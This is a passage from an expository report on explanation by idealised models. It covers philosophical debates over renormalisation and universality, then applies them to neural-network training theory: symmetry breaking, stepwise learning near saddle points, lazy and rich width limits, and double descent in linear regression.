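A real magnet has many more numbers to track, such as the strength of the interaction between a spin and its next-nearest neighbour. Physicists call a number *relevant* if it grows under renormalisation and *irrelevant* if it shrinks. The next-nearest-neighbour interaction can change the critical temperature, but near the transition its other effects shrink at each step, so it does not change the exponents. All the systems that end up at the same fixed point form a universality class.

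We can see details disappear in a simpler case that we can calculate exactly. We start with independent random numbers with an average of zero, add them in pairs and divide each sum by √2, then keep repeating this with the results. The spread stays the same, but the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, falls by a factor of √2 each time. This is because adding two numbers doubles the third moment (the average cube), and dividing by √2 reduces it by a factor of 2√2. For example, waiting times between clicks of a Geiger counter have a skewness of 2. After ten steps, when each result combines 1,024 waiting times, the skewness is about 0.06.

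The fixed point is the bell curve, and this is the central limit theorem in another form. Any distribution with a finite spread ends up there, but one with so many extreme values that its spread is infinite never does. The calculation therefore shows which details disappear, how fast, and which ones would have made a difference.

Only an infinite magnet exactly at Tc reaches its fixed point, because a finite correlation length shrinks with each halving. Batterman thinks the infinite magnet is needed to locate the fixed point, but stresses that the explanation is about real magnets. A large magnet near Tc starts close to the infinite critical one, and we can work out its behaviour from what happens around the fixed point. If its correlation length is a thousand atoms, the difference between the two magnets shows only after about ten halvings.

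### Lange's objections and McKenna's defence

*On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (Lange 2015) raises three objections to Batterman and Rice, one of which concerns the direction of explanation. A minimal model and a real fluid belong to the same universality class, and this relation is symmetric. If sharing a class were enough for the model to explain the fluid, the fluid would also explain the model, but nobody explains the behaviour of particles on a grid by pointing to water.

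He also argues that the account turns into the kind it was meant to replace. If a fluid behaves as it does because it belongs to a certain universality class, then belonging to that class is a feature it shares with the model.

His remaining objection is to the three questions. Someone can explain a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry without explaining why the fluid has that symmetry. Leaving that question open doesn't make the explanation incomplete.

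McKenna replies in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Lange is wrong about what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain why many different fluids behave alike. The grid is another instance of this pattern, so it doesn't explain water, and water isn't needed to explain the grid. Batterman makes a similar distinction with rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the raindrops may explain the details of one rainbow, but they don't explain why rainbows from very different showers have the same pattern of colours.

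In response to the charge of collapse, McKenna grants that members of a universality class have something in common. But a common-features account also uses the shared features to set a standard for how accurate a model must be, and knowing that two systems reach the same fixed point doesn't provide one. McKenna also thinks we have to answer the further questions before we use the grid in an explanation. Otherwise, for all we know, the grid's resemblance to water could be a mathematical coincidence.

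The defence works for patterns, but it does not answer Lange's first objection when the aim is to explain one particular target, as it usually is for people who study a trained network. For this purpose it is better to say that neither system explains the other. Water flows as it does because its molecules interact locally, conserve momentum and favour no direction, and the grid is a convenient way to work out what follows from these facts. The explanation then has a direction, because the flow depends on these features, but they don't depend on it. But this is a common-features account, and renormalisation provides the reason to trust it.

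### Povich on showing that and showing why

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that renormalisation can't answer the three questions by itself, though he allows that it might in combination with other methods. He says it shows that the details are irrelevant, but not why. Similarly, we may know that the cerebellum is irrelevant to consciousness without knowing why. Nor does renormalisation explain why water has no preferred direction. To explain that, one has to look at the molecules. The ordinary Navier-Stokes equations don't describe some liquid crystals, which do have a preferred direction because their molecules are shaped like rods.

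Povich is right about the third question, but less convincing about the second. He concedes that in the fluid case, the line between showing that something is true and showing why is blurry. In the example with random numbers, the arithmetic seems to be a complete explanation. The skewness disappears because each round of adding and rescaling reduces it by a fixed factor, and anyone who follows this knows why the original shape doesn't matter.

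He also argues that we don't need answers to the three questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain why they roll without saying why colour is irrelevant to rolling, or why such different things are all round. If every explanation also had to explain the facts it relies on, no explanation would ever be complete.

A small change to the example makes the irrelevance less obvious. Suppose we ask how fast the balls roll. A uniform solid ball that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ accelerates at

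(5/7) g sin θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its mass and radius have cancelled out of the equation, which tells us why they don't matter. But a thin hollow ball accelerates at (3/5) g sin θ, so how the mass is distributed does matter. Being round is enough to explain why things roll, but not how fast. For a familiar case like colour we already know what to ignore. When we don't, we need a derivation or an experiment to find out, and this is the situation with most idealised models.

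Batterman's later paper focuses on the same point. He accepts that a magnet and a fluid share a dimension and a symmetry, but thinks the main thing left to explain is why these features are the ones that matter. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve the quantum equations for a whole material. Even if the computer gave the right exponents, we would still not understand why they depend only on dimension and symmetry.

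Batterman makes a related criticism of physicists' usual shortcut. They start with an equation for the order parameter that leaves out the atoms and contains only terms that respect the symmetry. Alexander Franklin had argued that this approach explains universality better than averaging over blocks does. Batterman replies that the approach assumes what it should explain, because physicists first have to show that they can leave the atoms out.

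The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Povich calls renormalisation an essential method for finding out which features are relevant. On his own account, developed further in *Model and World* (2017), a model explains if it gives approximately true information about what the phenomenon being explained depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. He allows this information to be negative, such as a description of what a mechanism is not like. On this view, learning that the exponent doesn't depend on the atoms can be part of an explanation. The two sides still disagree about whether the demonstration of this independence belongs to the explanation or is only our evidence for it. Their disagreement makes little difference to deciding whether an explanation transfers, because we need the demonstration either way.

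### Whether renormalisation explanations are causal

Many philosophers treat renormalisation as a standard example of non-causal explanation. Alexander Reutlinger's argument starts from a system's *Hamiltonian*, the function that gives its energy. Each step of renormalisation replaces one Hamiltonian with another. Both describe the same system at the same moment, so the old one neither precedes nor causes the new one. If these steps explain the system's behaviour, the explanation isn't causal.

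Sullivan (2019) replies in *Universality caused* that this confuses a description with the way we arrived at it. Leaving out detail is never a causal process, but the resulting description can still be about causes. The first Hamiltonian describes how the spins act on one another, and later ones describe the same interactions more coarsely. An explanation can also cover many systems at once and still be causal. When a plane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts forwards because air pressure builds up at the back. A hydrogen balloon would do the same, for the same reason.

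She concludes that the arguments against these explanations being causal fail, but she doesn't claim to have proved that the explanations are causal. She also thinks that people in the debate are often trying to explain different things. Someone who asks why the mathematics leads to a fixed point will get a mathematical answer, but that answer is compatible with a causal account of why magnets behave as they do.

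An experiment supports part of her case. Physicists who grow magnetic films of different thicknesses find that films a few atoms thick have exponents close to those of a two-dimensional sheet, while thicker films have exponents close to those of a three-dimensional magnet. Changing the thickness is an intervention, so the exponent depends on something people can change. As with the bridges of Königsberg, though, nobody can change the theorem that connects the two. In this report's terms, the explanation is structural because it derives the exponent from dimension and symmetry, and it can also be causal.

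### Away from critical points

Renormalisation gives such strong results partly because critical points are special. The Bacta Review's *A New Kind of Science* notes that the method works only close enough to a critical point, which physicists who are fond of toy models sometimes forget. Away from critical points, "details matter intensely". For instance, the strength of a fridge magnet at room temperature depends on what it is made of.

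In *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice (2022) wants to extend the approach to living things, using examples such as the Vicsek model of flocking. Each particle in the model moves at a constant speed, and at every step it turns to the average direction of the neighbours within a fixed distance, plus some random noise. When the particles are crowded and the noise is low, they all end up moving in the same direction. Scientists have used this model for bacteria, fish, birds and people. The pattern doesn't depend on what makes the units move or what keeps their speeds similar. Rice concludes that no common cause or mechanism explains the pattern, and that scientists may use the model because it is in the same universality class as the real flocks.

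A common-features reply is available here, since the units in every case align with their neighbours, even if birds and bacteria do so in different ways. The claim about a universality class is also harder to establish for flocks than for magnets. In 1995, Tamás Vicsek and colleagues used simulations to estimate two exponents, 0.45 ± 0.07 for changes in noise and 0.35 ± 0.06 for changes in density. Hugues Chaté and colleagues later simulated much larger flocks and concluded that the order appears in a jump. If so, the order doesn't grow smoothly near the transition in the way these exponents describe. Similar behaviour in a simulation and a flock of starlings is a good reason to look for a shared explanation, but it doesn't show that there is one.

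### Conditions for transfer

This debate suggests four conditions for saying that an explanation transfers from an idealised model to a target.

An explanation from an idealised model must state its explanandum, the fact it is meant to explain. The mean-field model of a magnet can explain why a magnetic sheet has two ordered states without explaining its critical exponent, and roundness can explain why a ball rolls without explaining how fast. We can therefore ask whether a model transfers only for a particular explanandum, not in general. McKenna's defence supports this condition because it depends on distinguishing a pattern from a single case. Sullivan's complaint about ambiguous explananda supports it too.

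*A known regime.* We have to say where the explanation should hold and, ideally, why it fails elsewhere. Renormalisation is especially good for this. For example, it shows that the mean-field exponent is wrong in two and three dimensions but correct in more than four, where a spin has so many neighbours that fluctuations largely cancel out. This condition comes most directly from Batterman and Rice, because a detail that is irrelevant near a critical point may matter elsewhere. Povich would also accept it, since liquid crystals lack one of the features that the grid relies on.

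A bound on the model's error, or a measurement of it, matters most for common-features accounts, because they require a model to be accurate enough about the relevant features, and "enough" means little without a number. A bound is safer than a measurement but often much looser. For the combined waiting times, a standard theorem guarantees that the probability of falling below any given value differs from the bell curve's by less than 0.036. The largest actual difference is about 0.004. For the sheet, mean-field theory puts the critical temperature 76% too high, so it wrongly predicts that the sheet is magnetic at temperatures between the true value and the predicted one.

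*The explanation must include a demonstration that the omitted details don't matter.* This requirement is Batterman and Rice's main contribution, and their critics accept that scientists need such a demonstration at least as evidence. The ideal-rod explanation fails this requirement for the blunt pencil on a sloping desk, because levelling the desk would show that the omitted slope was responsible.

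The demonstration doesn't have to use renormalisation. Peierls's argument about the spins at the edge of a sheet proves that the two ordered states survive when each spin interacts only with its neighbours, so the mean-field magnet's false assumption does no harm for this explanandum. Where nobody has a proof, one can change the omitted detail and see whether the behaviour changes, as with the films of different thickness. This is the only option for most questions about neural networks, although some researchers hope to develop a form of renormalisation for them. Such a test covers only the details that someone thought to change, over the range they tried.

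## Symmetry breaking during network training

A magnet's energy is symmetric only if no outside field acts on it, but exchanging two hidden neurons in a neural network leaves the loss exactly unchanged, whatever the data. Training has to break this *permutation symmetry* before the network can use more than one hidden neuron.

### Why identical neurons stay identical

In the small network f(x) = a₁φ(w₁x) + a₂φ(w₂x), let e be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the network's output. The chain rule gives the gradients for neuron i:

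∂L/∂aᵢ = average of e·φ(wᵢx)

∂L/∂wᵢ = average of e·aᵢ·φ′(wᵢx)·x

Both neurons feed the same output, so e is the same for both. If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂, the gradients are equal too, so the neurons remain identical after this step and every later one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) prove this in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* for a general kind of layer whose units can be neurons, the filters of an image network or the attention heads of a language model.

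In Chris Olah's example, a network needs two hidden neurons to separate numbers near zero from numbers further out. If the two neurons start out identical, they stay identical and act as one, so training fails however long it runs.

Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The noise this adds doesn't break the symmetry, because a different batch changes e for both neurons in the same way. In a magnet, heat flips each spin separately, so noise alone can break the symmetry. In a network, something has to treat the two neurons differently, such as random starting weights, or dropout when it switches off one neuron and leaves the other on.

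### Learning in a two-layer linear network

Random starting weights let the neurons become different from one another, but this doesn't explain what the network learns first, or when. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) answered these questions for the linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The network's output is linear in its input, but the two weight matrices are multiplied together, so the equations for how the weights change during training are nonlinear.

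Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread out. All that matters about the data is then a matrix C of correlations between inputs and outputs. Under gradient flow with squared error,

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits C into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together. For example, suppose the input (1, 0) should give (4, 0) and the input (0, 1) should give (0, 1). This dataset has two modes, with strengths 4 and 1.

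If each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, the modes don't affect one another. Two numbers then describe each mode. Let a be the weight from its input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to its output pattern. They obey

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the network with two weights, for which a² − b² stays constant. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab changes as

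τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

So a mode grows slowly while u is small, speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s. Integrating the equation from a starting value u₀ gives

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u))].

The mode reaches half its final value, u = s/2, at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). Starting from u₀ = 0.001, this takes about 1.04τ for a strength of 4 and 3.45τ for a strength of 1, or roughly 100 and 350 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The loss in the table is half the sum of the squared errors.

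| Time | u for the mode of strength 4 | u for the mode of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

### Plateaus, jumps and saddle points

The loss hardly changes at first, falls steeply, levels off near 0.5 and then falls again. Smaller starting weights make these steps more distinct. A mode takes (τ/2s) ln 81 to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, whatever its starting value u₀, but each tenfold reduction in u₀ delays this rise by about 1.15τ/s. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the two modes reach half their final values at about 1.90τ and 6.91τ.

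The steps should disappear when the strengths are close. If the strengths were 4 and 3.8, the modes would reach the halfway point only 0.05τ apart, and the loss would fall once. A mode that starts at half its final value or more has no plateau.

During each plateau, the weights stay near a saddle point. Training starts near the saddle point where all the weights are zero, and later passes near another where the network has learned the strong mode but none of the weak one.

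These saddle points are symmetric. Reversing the signs of a and b leaves ab unchanged, and therefore the loss as well. A mode with a = b = 0 is unaffected by the reversal, but a learned mode has either a = b = √s or a = b = −√s, and the reversal turns one into the other. Adding the equations for a and b gives

τ d(a + b)/dt = (s − ab)(a + b),

so a + b never changes sign. If someone reversed both starting weights, the trained weights would have the opposite signs, while the loss curve and the function learned would stay the same. So the starting weights cause the sign. The strength of the mode, which comes from the data, explains the final value of ab and, together with u₀, the timing.

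With more hidden neurons, a mode can use any direction in the hidden layer rather than just one of two signs. Two training runs may learn the same modes in the same order, but one may store a mode mostly in the seventh neuron while the other spreads it over twenty neurons.

### The parameter-symmetry hypothesis

A *parameter symmetry* is a transformation of a network's weights that leaves all its outputs unchanged. The main hypothesis of *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is that breaking and restoring these symmetries largely determines how learning proceeds over time, how complex the learned function is, and how successive layers represent the data.

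The two-layer linear network shows how training can restore a symmetry. With the weight-decay penalty ½c(a² + b²), the equation for a = b becomes

τ da/dt = a(s − c − a²).

If c is less than s, the weights settle at a² = s − c. If c is larger than s, they shrink to zero, which is the symmetric state. With c = 2, the mode of strength 4 remains, with u = 2, and the mode of strength 1 disappears. The trained network is less complex than its size allows, by an amount that depends on the data. Ziyin and colleagues expect something similar to happen in general.

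They support the hypothesis with a mixture of theorems, experiments and conjectures:

| | Theorem | Experiment | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning over time | A network that starts in a symmetric state trains like one with fewer weights | The loss falls at about the times when neurons move apart | Jumps between symmetries dominate learning in general |
| Complexity | Under strong assumptions, weight decay limits the number of distinct neurons at a global minimum | The rank of the hidden layer stops growing with width | Ordinary training produces a similar limit, and the network's symmetry matches the complexity of the target |
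| Representation | Deep linear networks trained with SGD on differently transformed copies of the same data end up with matching layers | Removing symmetries from an image classifier makes its representations of each class more varied | Learning invariant representations requires parameter symmetry |

To study learning over time, Ziyin and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 64 neurons per layer to imitate another network of the same shape. They started the weights near zero and trained for 50,000 steps on 300 examples. They sorted the first-layer neurons by the size of their weights and measured the distance between the two neurons in each of the 63 neighbouring pairs. The loss dropped at about the same times as pairs crossed a threshold distance.

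This evidence is weaker than it looks. Weights that start near zero move apart as they grow, unless they grow in exactly the same way, so we would expect the distances between neurons to increase during any burst of learning. Measuring these distances can also miss the relevant symmetry. Zhang and colleagues find that networks mostly visit saddle points where neurons have zero, proportional or linearly dependent weights. Two linear neurons with incoming weights (0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0.5) act as one neuron, although their weights are far apart. The hypothesis allows for this because it covers symmetries besides permutation, but counting distant pairs would treat the two neurons as separate.

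The experiment on representations is more informative because it includes an intervention. After long training, an image classifier often produces nearly identical activations in its last layers for images of the same class, an effect called *neural collapse*. Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without its permutation symmetries. The network showed neural collapse with the symmetries, but activations still varied within each class when they were removed. The measured representations were low-rank in both networks, though less distinctly so without the symmetries. Removing symmetries also requires changing the network, for instance by adding fixed random numbers to it, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing the symmetries from other effects of that change.

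Ziyin and colleagues' results on complexity also depend on more than symmetry. The rank of the hidden layer stopped growing with width when they used weight decay or stochastic training. They accept that symmetry alone may be insufficient, that some of these phenomena may occur without it, and that a deeper principle may lie behind it. The linear calculation supports the first point, because the loss has the same sign symmetry for every value of s and c, but whether training breaks that symmetry depends on which is larger.

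### Stepwise learning outside the linear case

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of a linear network and a nonlinear network that used tanh. Both started from small random weights, without the special arrangement that keeps the modes separate. They trained on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features arranged in a tree-like hierarchy. In both networks the modes rose in S-shaped curves close to the predicted ones, with some delay. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for the nonlinear network probably depended on the problem.

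Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, work out part of that dependence. Suppose the first r layers of a deep network start with weights of size ε, and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. In a linear chain with one neuron per layer, the gradient for each small weight is proportional to the product of the other small weights. They therefore all grow at a rate proportional to w^(r−1), where w is their common size. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the length of the first plateau depends on ε in the same way in networks with smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh:

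| Small layers (r) | Length of the first plateau | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent of ε | None |
| 2 | Proportional to log(1/ε) | Adds a fixed amount |
| 3 | Proportional to 1/ε | Ten times longer |
| 4 | Proportional to 1/ε² | A hundred times longer |

The proof shows why leaving out the nonlinearity matters little here. With tanh, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers is no longer conserved, but it drifts at a rate that depends on zφ′(z) − φ(z), where φ is tanh and z is the input to a neuron. This expression is about −2z³/3 for small z, which is less than 1% of φ(z) when z is 0.1, so the conservation law nearly holds while the activations are small.

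Rawal and DeWeese also tested the law on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each r from 2 to 5, they set one constant using a single starting scale on MNIST, then predicted the plateau's length at other scales and on CIFAR-10. The predictions closely matched the medians of eight runs. They also remained accurate with finite steps and SGD.

This explanation carries over only for the first plateau, and only if the target has some linear correlation with the inputs. The plateau's length is inversely proportional to that correlation. For example, if the inputs are +1 or −1 and the target is x₁x₂, which is XOR, neither input is correlated with the target, so the theory makes no prediction.

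The number of features in a task can differ from the number of modes, so a target built from three nonlinear features need not produce three steps. Rawal and DeWeese show that in networks with a single output, all the features start to grow together, in proportions that depend only on the target and the inputs. This is consistent with the linear theory, because with one output the matrix C has a single row and therefore a single mode.

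Zhang and colleagues explain how a wide network can pass through a series of simpler stages during training. Suppose a narrow network has learned as much as it can, and one of its neurons is split into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, but its loss can usually fall further, so it is at a saddle point. They trained six kinds of small network, including some with ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) and some with simplified attention layers. In each, the loss paused while the network computed a function that one unit could compute, then fell to a level that required two.

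The six loss curves look much alike, but they don't all have the same cause. In linear networks, the stages are separate because the data make strong modes grow faster than weak ones in every neuron. In quadratic networks, whose hidden neurons square their input, the stages are separate because the starting weights give some neurons a head start.

A simplified calculation shows how much a head start matters. Suppose one neuron starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01. If each grows in proportion to its size, as in a linear network, the second is at 0.5 when the first reaches 1. If each grows in proportion to the square of its size, as in a quadratic network, the second has only reached about 0.02. So we can't conclude from a stepped loss curve alone that the steps follow the strengths of the modes. Repeating the training with different starting weights or different correlations in the data could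 test whether they do.

There is less theory for deep ReLU networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that along the best direction for leaving the origin, one singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This suggests that one mode grows first, but the guaranteed ratio is only 2 in the sixteenth layer. They also suggest, but don't prove, that these networks then visit a series of saddle points.

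Attention layers can learn in steps too. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model whose weights start near zero. In the first stage, the weights that control attention hardly change, because their gradient vanishes at the origin, while the other weights line up along one direction. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a result about two versions of a simplified attention layer. The loss drops sharply once if two of the layer's weight matrices are multiplied together in advance and trained as a single matrix, but it can fall in many steps if they are trained separately. Keeping the matrices separate adds a parameter symmetry, so this comparison favours Ziyin and colleagues' hypothesis about learning over time.

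Larger networks sometimes learn in steps too. Rawal and DeWeese cite reports of stepped loss curves in image networks, including transformers, when researchers varied the scale of the starting weights. But Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can learn smoothly from other starting weights. A smooth loss curve therefore suggests that the network is outside the range where the theory explains much, but it doesn't refute the theory.

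### What solvable settings have predicted

Simon and colleagues, arguing for a "learning mechanics", treat deep linear networks as one of two main kinds of solvable setting. These networks reproduce several behaviours of practical networks, such as sharp transitions and strong dependence on the starting weights. They also learn some parts of a task before others, which Simon and colleagues say closely resembles the way nonlinear networks often learn simple functions first. The resemblance is looser than for the first plateau, because "simple" means different things for different kinds of network. According to Zhang and colleagues, it means low-rank weights in a linear network, few kinks in the output of a ReLU network, and few heads in an attention layer.

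The other kind is the *linearised network*, which approximates the output as a linear function of small changes to the weights. The output can still be nonlinear in the input. With squared error, the loss is bowl-shaped and has no saddle points, so this model can't explain plateaus of this kind. It is good at predicting how well a trained network does on new data. Simon and colleagues report that it accurately predicts average test error for networks that stay close to the approximation, as certain very wide networks do.

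Linearised networks also can't explain how practical networks learn new features, because their hidden activations barely change during training, and they often overestimate how much data a network needs. Models that are nonlinear in both the input and the weights can do better, but Simon and colleagues say that each covers only part of what happens and that "no unified framework has emerged". They value solvable settings for showing researchers which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in real networks. This is a modest claim, and whether a particular explanation carries over still has to be settled case by case.

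### Comparison with the magnet

On the line a = b, the loss of the two-layer linear network is ½(s − a²)², a double well with a hill at zero. The equation for its weights also matches the one for the mean-field magnet. Just below the magnet's critical temperature, with ε = 1 − T/Tc,

dm/dt ≈ εm − m³/3,

while the network with weight decay has τ da/dt = (s − c)a − a³. The strength of the mode in excess of the weight decay corresponds to how far the magnet is below its critical temperature. At rest, a = √(s − c), so the network has the mean-field exponent of 1/2.

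Part of the explanation is the same for the magnet and the network. The sign symmetry allows only odd powers in the equation, and a linear and a cubic term give an exponent of 1/2. Fluctuations change the exponent of a real magnet, but the weights don't fluctuate under gradient flow, so the value 1/2 is exact for a single mode.

The match also depends on the number of layers. With three layers of equal weights, the equation becomes τ da/dt = a²(s − a³) − ca. For s = 1 and c = 0.01, a network that starts at a = 0.02 learns the mode, but if it starts at a = 0.005, a shrinks to zero. With two layers and the same s and c, the network would learn the mode from any positive start.

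The network doesn't have to be infinitely large for its symmetry to break. That requirement came from describing a magnet by a probability distribution, whereas gradient flow follows a single path to a single endpoint. Even with two weights and no weight decay, there are separate families of endpoints, one with positive weights and one with negative. The network stays at the endpoint it reaches, so we don't need a long waiting time to explain why the symmetry stays broken.

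No dataset can favour one hidden neuron over another, so the data do not act like an external field. They can only determine whether the symmetric state is unstable and how quickly the network leaves it. The starting weights, sometimes together with later noise, determine which neurons take on which role.

The noise in SGD depends on the current weights, unlike thermal noise in a magnet, which has the same temperature everywhere. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that SGD noise is weaker near symmetric states, so training tends to drift towards them, but they say this argument still lacks a formal treatment. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) adds that gradient flow may preserve structure left by the starting weights, while noisy, finite steps can erase some of it. An explanation that traces a neuron's role to its starting weights is therefore more reliable for a short run with small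 steps than for a long and noisy one.

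## Large-width and large-data limits: where idealised results hold and fail

The symmetry-breaking explanation doesn't need a limit of infinite size, since a network with two weights can break a symmetry. Many other results about networks rely on letting the width of each layer or the number of training examples grow without bound, which makes the equations solvable. As with the magnet, the answer can depend on how one takes the limit.

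### Two ways to widen a network

Suppose a network has N linear hidden neurons and has to return 1 for the input 1:

f(x) = (1/√N)(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N)x.

In a network of width N, the weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 1. The N products that make up the output have random signs, so their sum is roughly √N, and dividing by √N keeps the output about the same size at any width. The factor 1/√N also appears in every gradient, so each weight moves by only about 1/√N during training. These changes all move the output in the same direction, and together they change it by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1, so the output reaches its target although each weight hardly moves.

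If we divide by N instead, N small changes are no longer enough, so each weight has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as the width grows. The gradients are also smaller, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to N.

We can calculate the changes exactly under gradient flow. Each aᵢ + wᵢ grows by the same factor e^θ, and each aᵢ − wᵢ shrinks by it. If the output starts at zero, it equals √N sinh 2θ when we divide by √N and sinh 2θ when we divide by N. Training ends when the output reaches 1. Since a hidden neuron's activation for the input 1 is its weight wᵢ, this tells us how far the activations move:

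| Width N | Typical change in an activation, dividing by √N | Typical change, dividing by N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 47% |

The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two examples, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). In the limit with √N, called the *lazy* regime, the kernel stays at its starting value, so training amounts to linear regression on features fixed by the random starting weights. In the limit with N and the larger learning rate, called the *rich* regime, the kernel for the input 1 grows by 41% during training.

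*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) studies a broad family of scalings in which the size of the weights and the learning rate vary as powers of the width N. It proves that, excluding cases where training diverges or never changes the output, every infinite-width limit either changes the network's features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. With PyTorch's default scaling, the learning rate must shrink as 1/N to keep training stable, and the limit is lazy, meaning that it follows a fixed kernel. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result about frozen features to optimisers that adapt their step sizes. It adds that pretraining is useless in this limit, because fine-tuning a pretrained network would be no different from fine-tuning a random one.

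A network in the lazy limit is a linearised network and doesn't learn features, so the limit can't explain feature learning. Finite networks with the default scaling still learn features.

Yang and Hu tested both limits on Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the text around it. The numbers for American cities and states were essentially random in the lazy limit, but separated into a group for cities and a group for states in the rich limit. As finite networks with the rich scaling became wider, their performance on word analogies approached that of the rich limit, which is good evidence that it is the right limit for this task. Yang and Hu also trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. As they had predicted, the largest usable learning rate scaled as 1/N with width N under the default scaling and hardly changed under theirs.

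Whether a network trains lazily, fitting the data with little change to its weights, depends on the scale of its output rather than its width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. With its output multiplied by 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and lined up with those three neurons. The loss also fell with a multiplier of 30, but the weights barely moved. Changing the multiplier is an intervention on a finite network, so this part of the explanation has been checked outside the infinite-width limit.

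Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis* and say that no one has yet made it precise or proved it. They would consider it false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Even if the hypothesis is true, one still has to specify which infinite network a practical network approximates. For very deep networks, one can scale each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and transformers trained in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions. It isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

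### Linear regression and double descent

A model with fixed features can still explain facts that don't depend on how features change. One such fact may be *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a network or its dataset grows. The peak comes near the *interpolation threshold*, where the network can only just fit every training example.

Ordinary linear regression does this too. Suppose we fit p coefficients to n examples whose inputs are independent draws from a bell curve. The true coefficients have a total squared size of 1, and each answer contains random noise with variance σ². If several fits pass through every example, we choose the one with the smallest coefficients, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up. The average test error, beyond the noise itself, is then

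σ²p/(n − p − 1) when n is greater than p + 1, and

(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) when n is less than p − 1.

With 100 coefficients and a noise variance of 0.25, this gives:

| Examples | Extra test error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Going from 50 examples to 110 makes the predictions much worse. Near the threshold, the examples barely determine some combinations of coefficients, and a fit that passes through noisy answers needs very large values for those combinations. With far fewer examples, many perfect fits exist, including some with small coefficients, and with far more, the noise averages out. Without noise, the error has no peak and falls steadily to zero as n approaches p.

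ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* shows the peak in linear regression on three real datasets, about Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* reports it in image classifiers and translation transformers as network size, dataset size or training time increases. The formula above describes a finished fit, so it covers the effects of size and data but not of training time.

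Matching curves don't show that the explanation transfers, but the regression also predicts the effects of interventions, which we can test in a network. Noisier training labels should raise the peak, and penalising large weights should lower it. If a network behaved otherwise, we would need a different explanation of its peak.

Linear regression also reproduces *scaling laws*, in which a network's test loss falls as a power of its size, data or computing budget. Suppose a dataset varies in many directions, the kth direction contributes k^(−1.5) to the error until the regression learns it, and n examples are enough to learn the first n directions. The remaining error is about 2/√n, so a hundred times more data reduces it to a tenth. This explains why a power law could arise, but its exponent comes from the assumed k^(−1.5). Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework reliably predicts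 the exponents of realistic networks in advance, and that the architecture and optimiser may affect them.

An infinitely wide network trained on a fixed dataset can fit it perfectly, so this limit can't be used to study how the loss depends on size. Theorists therefore let the network and the dataset grow together in a fixed ratio. Harvard's *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026) refers to a study that applies renormalisation to this kind of regression.

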